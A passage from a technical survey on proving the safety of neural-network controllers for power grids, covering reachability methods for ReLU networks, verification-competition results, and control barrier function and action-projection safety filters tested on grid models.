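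| Method | Largest test | Guarantee for the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 40 states | None (convergence proved only without network errors) |
| Givens and colleagues | 13 states | Statistical |
| Jang and Xiao | 10 states | Statistical |
| Clement and colleagues | 6 states | Formal, for a neural model of the dynamics |

None of these tests involved a power grid. Most involved vehicles or robots, whose state variables interact differently from those of generators on a shared network.

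### Checking a learned controller or supervising it

An engineer can use the value function with a learned controller in two ways. One is to fix the trained policy π and ask from which states it is safe. The control is then no longer free, so only the disturbance remains to optimise over. Lin and colleagues add an error e in the controller's estimate of the state:

H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), d)

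For the single generator, suppose the controller is u = −c(ω + e), where the error e in the measured speed is at most E. The damping rises from k to k + c, but the disturbance bound also rises from D to D + cE. A stronger response to frequency therefore makes the generator more sensitive to measurement errors. Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway, where too high a gain on its sideways position made it over-correct.

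If π is a neural network, the minimum over e is hard to find exactly. Lin and colleagues instead use a network verifier to bound the commands that the network could issue at each grid point, then treat the worst command within those bounds as a disturbance. The resulting safe region is smaller but still valid, apart from the grid's numerical error. For a rover with three state variables, computing the bounds took about 30 minutes and solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation took about 20 seconds. For a simpler controller, they also simulated 10,000 random trajectories from each grid point, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states that they found by solving the equation.

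They compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets through both the network and the dynamics. In a similar rover problem, NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs after 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times as large after 2.5 seconds. Part of this gap arose because NNV was set to enclose the set in a box at every step, which causes wrapping. Without the boxes, the ratio at one second fell from 2.4 to 2.0, but the computation became intractable beyond that time.

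The other use leaves the control free, so the region where V is positive depends only on what the equipment can do and stays valid when someone retrains the controller. Any policy can run inside the region, as long as a supervisor switches to the control that maximises H before the state leaves.

The two uses can give very different answers. Suppose the controller and the disturbance can each inject up to 0.1 in the single-generator example. For one swing from an angle of 0.29, the largest safe speed is 1.29 with the best control, 1.08 under a policy that does nothing, and 0.83 under one that always pushes the rotor forward. The limit is 1.29 for any supervised policy, so the two lower figures show how much safety a poor policy loses without supervision.

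Clement and colleagues tested a supervisor on a simulated model racing car. The supervisor replaced the main controller's command whenever the predicted next state fell outside the proven region. The car crashed in all five runs with the main controller alone and in four with the backup controller alone, but in none with the supervisor. The supervisor intervened 58% of the time on average. When the car's predicted state was already outside the region, a case the proof does not cover, the car braked.

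A supervisor of this kind normally needs to know the true state. Lin and colleagues could include estimation errors because their policy was fixed. When the control is free to vary, the best command depends on what the controller can infer from its measurements, which changes the underlying game. They leave that problem to future work, but it matters for power grids because a supervisor would have to estimate many of the rotor angles.

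## Enclosing a neural controller inside the loop

Lin and colleagues bounded a neural network's commands separately at each point of a state-space grid, which is feasible only with a few state variables. Zonotope methods track one set of states for the whole power system, so they must enclose every command the neural network could produce for any state in that set. They must also preserve the link between each state and its command, because otherwise a controller that stabilises the power system can appear to destabilise it.

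### One control period

A digital controller works in periods. It reads its measurements, computes a command and holds that command constant until the next reading, a scheme called sample-and-hold control. The reachability computation follows the same cycle:

1. The program takes the current set of states and finds every measurement the controller could receive, including measurement error.
2. It encloses every command the network could issue for those measurements.
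3. It adds the command u to the model as an extra state variable with du/dt = 0. The command is uncertain but constant, so unlike a free disturbance it cannot vary in time with a rotor's swings.
4. It propagates the enlarged set to the end of the period, usually in many short time steps, and checks the limits along the way.
5. It discards the old command and returns to the first step.

If the command enters the balance equations of a DAE model, the program must also solve for the voltages again at the start of each period, as it does after a fault.

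For a linear model, one formula covers a whole period of length T:

x(t + T) = Φ x(t) + Γ u

Φ describes what the grid does without control, and Γ describes the effect of the held command. If the program knows only that u lies in some interval, Γu acts like a disturbance and can only enlarge the set. If it knows that u = Kx + e, where e is a small error, the formula becomes

x(t + T) = (Φ + ΓK) x(t) + Γe

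The controller's stabilising effect is now part of the matrix, and only the error enlarges the set.

### Interval bounds

Let x be a frequency deviation between −0.1 and 0.1 Hz, and let the deviation one period later be

x' = x + 0.5u

Suppose a trained network computes u = −x. It can do so with two neurons that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise:

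u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

Every deviation halves in one period, so the exact next set is [−0.05, 0.05].

The simplest way to enclose the command is to pass intervals through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron receives an input between −0.1 and 0.1 and returns a value between 0 and 0.1. The command is the difference between the two outputs, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the program adds half of this interval to the interval for x, the next set becomes [−0.15, 0.15].

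The network issues every command in the interval for u, so the interval is not too wide. The error comes from combining x = 0.1 with u = 0.1, when the network's command at that state is −0.1. If the program combines values this way in every period, the set grows by half each time. After four periods it extends beyond the usual limit of 0.5 Hz, although the true deviation is at most about 0.006 Hz.

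In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier methods for passing only a range of commands to the reachability tool, since no ordinary controller would apply both extreme commands at the same state. A good network verifier does not solve this problem if it still passes only a range. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) also warn that combining a network verifier directly with a reachability tool can give overly conservative sets.

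Splitting the initial set reduces the error. With ten equal pieces, the intervals for the example combine to [−0.06, 0.06]. But splitting the range of each of the 15 dynamic variables in Althoff's 14-bus grid into ten would produce 10¹⁵ pieces.

### Linear relaxation, layer by layer

A linear relaxation encloses each neuron between two sloping lines instead of two constants. If a neuron's input z lies between p and q, with p negative and q positive, then

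αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ q (z − p) / (q − p)

for any α between 0 and 1. If the range of z does not include zero, the ReLU is itself a straight line over that range and the relaxation is exact.

In the example, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.05. With α = 0.5, the lines for the two neurons combine to

−x − 0.05 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.05

This bound is still a function of x. Substituting it into the equation for x' gives 0.5x ± 0.025, so the next set is [−0.075, 0.075]. This set is wider than the exact one but narrower than the initial one, which is enough to show that the deviation shrinks.

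Interval bounds on the pair (x, u) give the segment vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), so the state and the command vary independently. The linear relaxation gives (0.1, −0.1) and (0, 0.05). The first of these vectors moves the state and the command together, and the second is the remaining error.

The result depends on the slope α. With α = 0, the next set is [−0.1, 0.1], so the analysis shows no improvement. With α = 1, it is exactly [−0.05, 0.05]. The best slope differs from case to case, and the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN can search for good values, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

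For deeper networks, the verifier works backward from the output. It first writes the command as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To find an upper bound, it substitutes the upper line for each neuron whose weight is positive and the lower line for each neuron whose weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the substitution until only the measurements remain. Drawing the lines requires the input range of every neuron, which the verifier can find by applying the same procedure to the part of the network that leads to that neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

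For linear plants, Everett and colleagues turn these bounds into linear programmes. For each face of the next reachable set, their method uses whichever linear bound on the command pushes the face further out, then maximises over the current set. Together with splitting, this reduced conservatism by a factor of five and computing time by a factor of 150 compared with an earlier method based on semidefinite programming. They also applied the method to a system with 270 state variables, so it can handle large linear plants.

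Jafarpour and colleagues handle nonlinear plants in continuous time. They build a system with twice as many variables, one for the lower bound and one for the upper bound of each state, and use linear relaxation to bound the controller's commands. A single simulation of this system gives a box around the reachable set. This is fast, but the wrapping effect makes the boxes looser when lightly damped rotors swing.

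A program can also bound the states over several control periods at once by treating the periods as one long formula. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) compares this with the usual one-step method, which encloses the states in a new box after every period. The long formula avoids the intermediate boxes and gives tighter bounds, but takes more computation. When the formula covers the whole horizon, this is called one-shot analysis.

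### Polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

Straight lines leave a gap wherever an activation function bends. A polynomial zonotope narrows this gap by allowing powers and products of the factors β:

c + β1 g1 + β2 g2 + β1² g3 + β1β2 g4

Such a set can be curved. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the parabola 0.5z + 5z² + 0.00625 stays within 0.00625 of the ReLU, while the best straight line is off by up to 0.025. In the example, the parabolas for both neurons contain 5x², which cancels when the program subtracts one from the other. The command then stays within 0.0125 of −x, and the next set is about [−0.056, 0.056].

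The extra precision requires more terms. With 100 factors there are 5,050 squares and pairwise products, so a program has to merge or drop small terms, as it does with ordinary zonotopes.

A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval for everything the polynomial misses:

x(t) ∈ p(x(0), t) + I

If the program also writes the command as a polynomial in x(0), the state and command remain linked because both are expressed in terms of x(0). The method does not track this link for the uncertainty in the interval I, so it loses precision as I grows.

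Current tools combine these sets in different ways. Geretti and colleagues report on nonlinear systems in a verification competition that has a separate category for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round of that category in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS) for Continuous and Hybrid Systems Plants*. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach uses Taylor models for the plant and inserts them into linear bounds on the network. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but passes zonotopes through the network.

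### Hybrid zonotopes and exact results

A ReLU network is made of straight pieces, so for a linear plant the exact next set is a union of sets with flat faces. A hybrid zonotope can represent such a union. It adds factors that may only be −1 or 1, along with linear equations that tie the factors together:

{ c + G ξ + H b : each ξi between −1 and 1, each bi equal to −1 or 1, A ξ + B b = d }

Each neuron whose input can be positive or negative gets a binary factor that selects one of the two linear pieces of the ReLU. The set therefore represents the relation between measurement and command exactly. In the example, only two of the four combinations of binary factors matter. The second neuron is active when x is positive, and the first is active when x is negative. The next reachable set is exactly [−0.05, 0.05].

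Each undecided neuron adds one binary factor to the set in every control period, so 20 undecided neurons in each of ten periods add 200 binary factors. To find the extent of the set along each of n axes, the program must solve 2n optimisation problems with these factors as yes-or-no variables.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) reduces this computation with two adjustable parameters. One controls how readily the method merges neurons with similar output ranges. The other controls when it replaces the two pieces of a ReLU with the triangle that encloses them, which needs no binary factor. The method first replaces neurons whose input range lies mostly on one side of zero, because their triangles are thin. For inputs between −0.01 and 0.1, the triangle's height at zero input is 0.009, compared with 0.05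 for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. The result is exact when both parameters are zero.

Branch-and-bound starts with approximate bounds and tightens them toward an exact answer. Alpha-beta-CROWN first computes linear bounds. If these cannot prove the property, it cuts the box of inputs in two, usually along the input with the greatest influence on the bound, and recomputes the bounds on each half. Smaller boxes leave fewer neurons undecided. In the example, one cut at x = 0 settles both neurons and makes the linear bounds exact, whereas interval bounds with the same cut still give [−0.1, 0.1]. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out before every box passes, the result is inconclusive.

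The table compares the enclosures on the example. The last column assumes that the program stores only an interval for x between periods.

| Enclosure | Command | Largest deviation after one period | After five periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.15 Hz | 0.76 Hz |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0.5 | −x ± 0.05 | 0.075 Hz | 0.024 Hz |
| Polynomial zonotope | −x ± 0.0125 | 0.056 Hz | 0.006 Hz |
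| Hybrid zonotope | −x | 0.05 Hz | 0.003 Hz |

No known exact verification method is fast for every network. Sasaki and colleagues note that neural network verification is NP-complete, so an exact algorithm that always finished in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP. This does not prove that exact methods must take exponential time. It also applies to the hardest networks, and a trained frequency controller may not be among them.

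### How often the controller acts

Each control period requires a new enclosure of the network. Over ten seconds, a controller that acts once a second needs ten enclosures, while one that acts every 0.02 seconds needs 500. Each enclosure adds some error, which the next one has to cover. Updating a controller more often usually improves control, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) cites earlier studies of a taxiing aircraft in which more frequent updates reduced the area that could be proved safe.

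The same difficulty appears in one of the competition's problems, where a network balances a pole on a cart and updates its command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. CORA completed the proof only after the initial range of each variable was reduced to 40% of its original width. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the problem is so hard because the control steps are frequent.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoid repeated enclosures by assuming that the controller acts continuously. They divide the state space into cells, fit a linear control law to the network in each one, and bound the difference between the two. An ordinary reachability tool can then analyse the plant with this simpler law. The fit must hold wherever the state may go during a time step, so they guess a region and then check it, much as Althoff's algorithm does with the linearisation error. For a network that controls frequency,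 the simpler law would be a droop law with a bounded error.

A proof for continuous control does not automatically apply to a sampled controller. Suppose dx/dt = u and u = −5x. Under continuous control, x decays to zero. If the controller instead holds each command for 0.5 seconds, x is multiplied by 1 − 5 × 0.5 = −1.5 in every period, so it oscillates and grows.

A property can also hold under sampled control but fail under continuous control. In another competition problem, a pendulum must enter a given range of angles within half a second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that it does so under sampled control, but immrax, which supports only continuous control, found a trajectory that arrives too late. In the previous year's report, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) attributed conflicting results on two problems to this difference. For a grid, an analyst would have to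 model the controller's actual update rate or bound the effect of ignoring it.

### Policies that choose from a list of actions

Some learned policies choose from a set of actions, such as opening a transmission line, instead of computing a continuous command. The network typically scores each action, and the policy takes the one with the highest score. A small change in the measurements can then produce a completely different command.

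If one action has the highest score throughout the current set of states, the program can apply that action and continue as usual. To prove that an action scores highest, it should bound the differences between scores instead of each score separately. Suppose that keeping a line closed scores 1 + 3x and opening it scores 0.9 + 3x, for x between −0.1 and 0.1. The two ranges of scores overlap (0.7 to 1.3 and 0.6 to 1.2), but the first score is always 0.1 higher, so the policy keeps the line closed.

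The set branches when it crosses a decision boundary, where two actions tie for the highest score. The program can cut the set there, as it does at a relay's threshold, and follow each part under its own action. It can also apply both actions to the whole set, which is valid but applies each action to some states where the policy would never choose it. In either case the branches multiply, and three possible actions in each of five successive periods can produce 243 branches. Each switched line also changes the power-flow equations, so different branches need different grid models. Merging the branches into one set keeps the number down, but the merged set may contain states that no branch reaches.

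The competition's closest problem is an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Every second, it gives the pilot one of nine instructions, such as to climb or not to descend. It uses a different network depending on the previous instruction, and each network has three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. At each step, CROWN-Reach bounds each instruction's score and checks that only one instruction is possible. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for such a policy and used custom algorithms.

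These runs finished in under half a second, but they avoided most of the branching in the original specification, which allows up to three accelerations each second, or as many as 59,049 sequences over ten seconds. The tools treated four initial climb rates separately and fixed a rule for how the pilot responds. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, the three tools proved two of the four cases safe and found violations in the others. When the pilot chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest together at each step, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved only one case safe.

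### Neural generation control in four areas

In *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Gates, Newton and Gatsis (2023) tested neural controllers that perform automatic generation control on a model power grid. The grid has four areas connected in a chain, each with four state variables: rotor angle, frequency, mechanical power and steam valve position.

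Each area has one network for each neighbouring area, with two hidden layers of ten neurons. The six networks together have 120 hidden neurons. Gates and colleagues trained them to imitate model predictive control, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to choose the next command. An area's command is the sum of its networks' outputs, clipped to the equipment's limits. The clipping can be written with two more ReLUs, so the analysis treats it as part of the network:

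clipped v = b − ReLU(b − a − ReLU(v − a))

Here a and b are the lower and upper limits.

The method describes each ReLU, with input z and output r, by the quadratic constraints r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r(r − z) = 0. It combines relaxed versions of these constraints with the equations for the area, and uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, to bound how far each state variable can move in one step. The constraints include both the measurements and the command, so the method preserves the link between them within each step. Between steps, it keeps only a box for each area.

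Analysing each area separately saves a great deal of time, because an area's next state depends only on the area itself and its neighbours. In the study's test on a line of five vehicles with similar controllers, the divided method took 21 seconds and the undivided one more than 11 hours. Both gave the same bounds, whereas dividing Althoff's 14-bus grid made the computed set grow uncontrollably. The vehicle bounds probably matched because both methods store only boxes between steps, so dividing the system discards no further correlations.

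The grid test was narrow, covering only three steps of one second each. The initial frequency in each area could vary by only ±10⁻⁷, which is less than 0.00001 Hz whether the unit is radians per second or a fraction of nominal frequency. Althoff's initial range for the 14-bus grid was more than 2,000 times as wide. Load changed by 0.15 in every area at once, but the analysis treated this change as known exactly, so the result does not account for uncertainty in load or renewable output.

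The model is also linear and contains no bus voltages. When Gates and colleagues converted it to one-second steps, they held the neighbouring areas' states constant during each step, although those states keep changing in the continuous model. They did not bound the resulting error. The reachable sets apply only at the ends of the steps, so they could miss a dip in frequency within a step. The plots compare the sets with simulated trajectories but not with a frequency limit. The study shows that a program can enclose several cooperating networks in a simplified grid model, but it does not certify safety under a realistic disturbance.

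None of these studies encloses a trained neural network inside a nonlinear grid DAE. The work on nonlinear grids by Althoff and by Zhou and colleagues does not include neural networks, and none of the competition's 12 neural-control problems involves a power grid.

### What current tools can handle

The competition indicates how far such a proof would have to go beyond current practice. Four tools took part in 2026. The networks had at most about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six continuous outputs. The largest plants, a quadrotor and an airplane, had 12 state variables and no algebraic equations, which makes them smaller than even Althoff's 14-bus grid.

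The table shows computing times for five of the problems. "Not proved" means that the tool ran but could not complete the proof.

| Problem | State variables | Control period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 0.1 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 4 | 0.2 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 0.1 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
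| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.02 s | 227 s, smaller initial set | Not proved | No result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 1 s | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

The number of state variables explains little of the difference. CORA proved the quadrotor safe in half a minute but could not prove the docking spacecraft safe, even though the spacecraft has linear dynamics and a third as many variables. Its simulations of the spacecraft looked stable while the reachable set exploded. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, which limits speed as a nonlinear function of distance. The range of initial states matters too. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor safe when the initial positions and velocities varied by 0.004 instead of 0.4, and the spacecraft safe when the range of initial velocities was half as wide. Training also has a large effect, since CORA needed only 2.3 seconds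 for a version of the robot's network trained to be robust.

Progress from 2025 to 2026 was mostly in speed. The 2025 round had five tools and the same 12 problems as the 2026 round. The tools that returned in 2026 proved essentially the same cases, and JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

Verifiers can analyse much larger networks in isolation than in a closed loop, where the error from one period becomes part of the input to the next. Nath and colleagues put the practical limit for closed loops at a few hundred neurons. For planners with millions of parameters, they use the planner only to produce a fixed reference path, then verify a separate controller of at most 100 neurons that follows it. A similar arrangement might suit Shamseldein's transformer for generation control, which is far larger than the networks in the competition. The proof would cover the small controller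 only as it follows one particular schedule from the transformer, so a new schedule would need a new proof.

Alpha-beta-CROWN is also difficult to apply to grids because it requires a box of inputs and an explicit sequence of operations from them to the output. The balance equations provide no such sequence for bus voltages, which also kept Ariadne from analysing the 14-bus grid. In principle, an analyst could make the voltages and angles additional inputs and require the safety property only where the balance equations hold, since the verifier accepts conditions of the form "if A, then B". For the 30-bus benchmark this would add 59 inputs, each of which the verifier might need to split. Li and colleagues also compute reachable sets in discrete time, so a proof about the continuous grid would need a separate bound on its behaviour between steps.

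The local frequency controllers of Cui and colleagues would be a more promising first case. Each has a single input, so with ReLUs its response is piecewise linear, and a program can list the points where the slope changes and find a tight linear bound over any range. Ten such controllers require ten one-dimensional enclosures, however large the grid is. The main difficulty would then be the nonlinear grid equations, which Althoff's method already handles for grids with 14 and 30 buses.

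## Proving safety without enclosing the network: command limits and safety filters

Researchers cannot yet enclose a trained network inside a nonlinear grid model, so they also look for proofs that don't depend on the network's weights and therefore stay valid after retraining. An analyst can account for every command the equipment could carry out, correct unsafe commands before they reach the equipment, or train only networks whose structure guarantees stability.

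### Any command within the actuator limits

An inverter rated at 10 MW cannot inject more than 10 MW, whatever the network outputs. The analyst can therefore replace the network with a disturbance that takes any value within the actuator's limits. As long as those limits hold, the resulting certificate covers every policy, including a transformer with millions of weights, a policy that chooses from a list of actions, or a controller that an attacker has taken over.

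This means the analysis cannot account for whether the policy helps. In the earlier example, the generator's frequency starts within 0.02 Hz of 60 Hz and its power shortfall is between 20 and 34.5 MW. Without a controller, the frequency stays above 59.55 Hz for two seconds, which is within the 59.5 Hz limit. If a learned policy can charge or discharge a battery at up to 10 MW, discharging at full power would raise the lower bound to 59.67 Hz. But the analysis must also allow for a policy that charges the battery at full power during the shortfall, which lowers the bound to 59.42 Hz. The safety certificate holds only if the battery's limit is 3.5 MW or less, and a smaller limit also reduces how much a good policy can help.

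However, the limits can depend on the state. Suppose the inverter's firmware blocks charging when the frequency is below 60 Hz and blocks discharging when it is above 60 Hz. Then no policy can make the shortfall worse, and the lower bound returns to 59.55 Hz with the full 10 MW available. A safety filter extends this idea by using a model of the grid to calculate which commands are safe at each moment.

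### The barrier condition

Let h(x) be a function that is positive inside the limits and zero on them. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the limits, α(h) is large, so h may fall quickly. At the limit α(h) is zero, so h may not fall at all. With α(h) = ah, h shrinks no faster than e^(−at) and never becomes negative. If some available command satisfies the condition at every safe state, h is a control barrier function.

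When the command enters the model linearly, as in dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, the condition is linear in u. The filter can then find the closest safe command by solving a small quadratic programme:

minimise |u − unet|²

subject to ∇h · (f(x) + B(x)u) + α(h) ≥ 0 and umin ≤ u ≤ umax

Here unet is the network's command. If it already meets the constraints, the filter passes it on unchanged.

For the generator, take h = ω + 0.5, with ω in hertz, and a shortfall of 34.5 MW. With a = 1 per second, the condition becomes

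u ≥ 34.5 + 22ω − 133(ω + 0.5)

At 60 Hz the right-hand side is −32 MW, so the filter does nothing. If the network leaves the battery idle, the filter first intervenes at 59.71 Hz, and holding the frequency at 59.5 Hz requires 23.5 MW from the battery. With a = 5, the filter intervenes only at 59.54 Hz and must then act more abruptly.

A 10 MW battery cannot do this. With a = 1, the required command exceeds 10 MW at 59.62 Hz, and below that frequency no available command satisfies the condition. So h is not a control barrier function for this battery, even though it describes the frequency limit correctly. A Hamilton-Jacobi value function would account for the battery's limit, but computing one is feasible only for systems with a few state variables.

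### Filters for inverters, and their side effects

The calculation above also assumes that the filter knows the shortfall. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) starts from an ideal filter that needs the state of every generator and load. It then derives a local version that uses only the frequency at the inverter and its rate of change, which reflects the power imbalance. The local filter's command approaches the ideal one with a short time constant.

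The filter was tested in an EMT simulation of a 39-bus grid with five inverters, using a tight frequency limit of 0.07 Hz either side of nominal. After load increases totalling 525 MW, several inverter frequencies broke the limit without the filter, and none did with it. When the inverters were given power limits, two of them saturated and the frequency at one of those fell below the limit. The safety proof assumes unlimited power. It also covers only the ideal filter on a linear model with the DC approximation, although separate bounds limit how far the local version can deviate from the ideal one. The inverters used ordinary droop control, so the test included no learned policy.

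The filter's speed also matters, because the simulated frequencies stayed within the limit for time constants up to about 0.012 seconds but crossed it with slower filters. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns of a conflicting requirement, since differentiating a measured frequency amplifies its noise. It therefore recommends designing the frequency measurement, the derivative estimate and the filter together.

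Filters can also harm performance while keeping the system safe. In the generator example, a large enough battery would bring the frequency to rest at 59.5 Hz and hold it there with 23.5 MW until the battery ran out, because the barrier condition does not require the frequency to recover. Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, warn that a filter can create new resting points or unbounded trajectories even when the original controller always returns the system to its target. To detect such behaviour, they train a neural network to imitate the filter, compute reachable sets with that network, and enlarge the sets by a bound on the imitation error. This check again requires enclosing a network, though one that can be much smaller than the policy.

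### Action projection with reachable sets

Instead of a barrier function, a filter can use a reachable set computed for all available commands at once. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, do this in three steps:

1. Starting from the current state, they compute the reachable set with the command as an extra, constant state variable that can take any allowed value.
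2. Where this set overlaps an unsafe region, they work out which commands cause the overlap.
3. They replace the network's command with the closest one that avoids every unsafe region.

The second step works only if the set records which command leads to which state. For the generator with its 10 MW battery, the frequency deviation after two seconds is

ω = −0.348 + 0.128 β1 − 0.093 β2 + 0.014 β3

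with each β between −1 and 1. The command is 10β1 MW, β2 represents the uncertain shortfall, and β3 the error in the measured frequency. The filter can choose β1 but must allow for every β2 and β3, so it needs

−0.348 + 0.128 β1 − 0.107 ≥ −0.5

This gives β1 ≥ −0.35. The filter therefore permits every command from charging at 3.5 MW to discharging at 10 MW. If the network commands charging at 8 MW, the filter reduces this to 3.5 MW. The command-limit method also restricted discharging to 3.5 MW, because it cut the battery's rating in both directions.

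A polynomial zonotope keeps the terms such as β1² and β1β2 that appear in a nonlinear model, so the filter rejects fewer safe commands than it would with an ordinary zonotope. The safe commands may then form several separate regions, and finding the closest one requires mixed-integer optimisation. Kochdumper and colleagues also offer a faster version that encloses the polynomial zonotope in an ordinary one, but it rejects some safe commands.

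Kochdumper and colleagues list several advantages of projection over barrier functions, which are often hard to find, tend to exclude many safe states, and do not easily accommodate actuator limits or measurement errors. But projection, unlike a barrier function, checks safety only up to its horizon. If the generator's battery charges at 3.5 MW for two seconds in the worst case, the frequency reaches 59.5 Hz and is still falling, and even full discharge cannot stop the fall. Kochdumper and colleagues reduce this risk by planning further ahead than they execute. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes a stricter option, which requires the next reachable set to lie inside a control-invariant set, from which a safe command always exists. Finding such a set for a grid is itself hard.

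Kochdumper and colleagues tested their method on cars and quadrotors with at most ten state variables, including a physical model racing car. They computed reachable sets in advance to save time. *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) applies projection to a power system that may have to operate while disconnected from the main grid. It works backward from the storage limits to find storage levels from which the system can get through a disconnection. This protects the energy supply but does not address frequency or voltage transients.

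### A filter and a reachability proof on the full grid equations

Albustami and colleagues combine a barrier filter with a zonotope computation in *Power System CBFs*, and unlike the inverter study they keep the full DAE model. For the voltage v at a generator's bus they use

h = (v − 0.95)(1.05 − v)

The filter adjusts the reference voltage of the generator's exciter, the device that controls its magnetic field. This command passes through several lags before it affects v, so it does not appear in dh/dt. Albustami and colleagues therefore apply the barrier condition repeatedly:

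ψ1 = dh/dt + α1(h)

ψ2 = dψ1/dt + α2(ψ1)

and so on, until the command appears. This takes three derivatives for generator speeds and four or five for voltages. The filter keeps the last ψ from going negative. If the earlier ones and h also start at zero or above, they all stay there. The filter must measure or estimate the load derivatives that appear in these formulas, along with the full state of the grid.

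If no available command satisfies the condition, the filter relaxes the condition by a slack variable and penalises the slack. The table shows the simulation results for Kundur's two-area system, a test grid with four generators, and for the 39-bus grid. It gives the largest deviation from nominal, calculated from the reported values of h.

| Grid | Disturbance | Limit | Without filter | With filter |
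|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundur, voltage filter | Loads rise 5% in 0.2 s | 0.05 p.u. | 0.043 p.u. | 0.028 p.u. |
| Kundur, voltage and speed filter | Loads rise 5% in 0.2 s | 0.05 p.u. | 0.095 p.u. | 0.034 p.u. |
| Kundur, speed filter | Loss of a generator | 0.5 Hz | 0.66 Hz | 0.62 Hz |
| 39-bus, speed filter | Loss of a generator | 0.5 Hz | 0.25 Hz | 0.09 Hz (filter idle) |
| 39-bus, voltage filter | Loads rise 15% in 1 s | 0.05 p.u. | 0.159 p.u. | 0.081 p.u. |
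| 39-bus, voltage filter | Loads rise 20% in 2 s | 0.05 p.u. | Collapse after 2.6 s | 0.091 p.u. |

In the last case, the filter prevented a voltage collapse but could not keep the voltage within its band, because its commands could shift each reference voltage by at most 0.10 per unit.

The same 5% ramp produces two different deviations without a filter, and the 39-bus speeds improve even though the filter issued no command. Something other than the filter must have differed between these runs, so the size of the filter's benefit is uncertain.

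The filter gives no strict safety guarantee for any of these simulations. The safety theorem requires zero slack, but every run in which the filter acted used some. A further theorem bounds how far h can fall below zero when slack is used.

The reachability proofs cover milder disturbances, in which loads rise by 2% and stay within a 1% forecast tube:

- **Kundur:** The voltages at all four generator buses stayed at least 0.0131 per unit inside their limits for 1.5 seconds. By the end the computed ranges were 0.042 to 0.052 per unit wide, about half the permitted band.
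- **39-bus:** All ten generator speeds stayed at least 0.400 Hz inside their limits for 2.5 seconds. The computation took about 8 minutes.

In both cases, all 50 simulated trajectories lay inside the computed tube. The 39-bus model has more than 170 algebraic variables, compared with 59 in Althoff's 30-bus benchmark. This is a notable advance in scale, although the disturbance is much gentler than a fault.

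### Did the certified cases test the filter?

The zonotope program never encloses the filter's quadratic programme. One mode assumes the filter does nothing, and another lets the filter's output be any signal within its limits, as in the command-limit method. Albustami and colleagues do not state which mode produced the two certificates.

The filter would not have acted on the 39-bus grid, because it saves time by ignoring a frequency limit until the deviation exceeds about 0.11 Hz, and the certified speeds stay within 0.1 Hz. If the program assumed an idle filter, the certificate covers only the grid's ordinary governors. The result would be much stronger if the program allowed any command within the limits, because the certificate would then also cover any learned policy that obeys them.

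The Kundur case is less clear. The filter may have changed some commands, because it starts to account for a voltage limit at a deviation of about 0.011 per unit and the certified range extends to 0.037.

All the experiments used the simulator's standard exciters, governors and stabilisers, not learned policies. The theory does allow a neural network as the original controller if its output changes continuously and at a bounded rate with the state. A ReLU network meets this condition, but a policy that switches between discrete actions does not.

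Other restrictions limit what the method can prove today. Albustami and colleagues could not certify the severe voltage cases because the filtered voltages actually leave the band. The theory excludes limiters and deadbands. The filter can protect voltages only at buses with a generator, and on the 39-bus grid it covered seven of those buses, partly because some of the others started outside the band.

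The filter also must prepare symbolic formulas for all the derivatives. Preparing them took seconds for the Kundur grid and minutes for the 39-bus grid, but did not finish in practical time for a 140-bus grid with about 600 algebraic variables. In operation, the filter took 15 milliseconds on average in the most demanding case, within its 20-millisecond time step, but sometimes took up to 87 milliseconds.

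### Networks that are stable by construction

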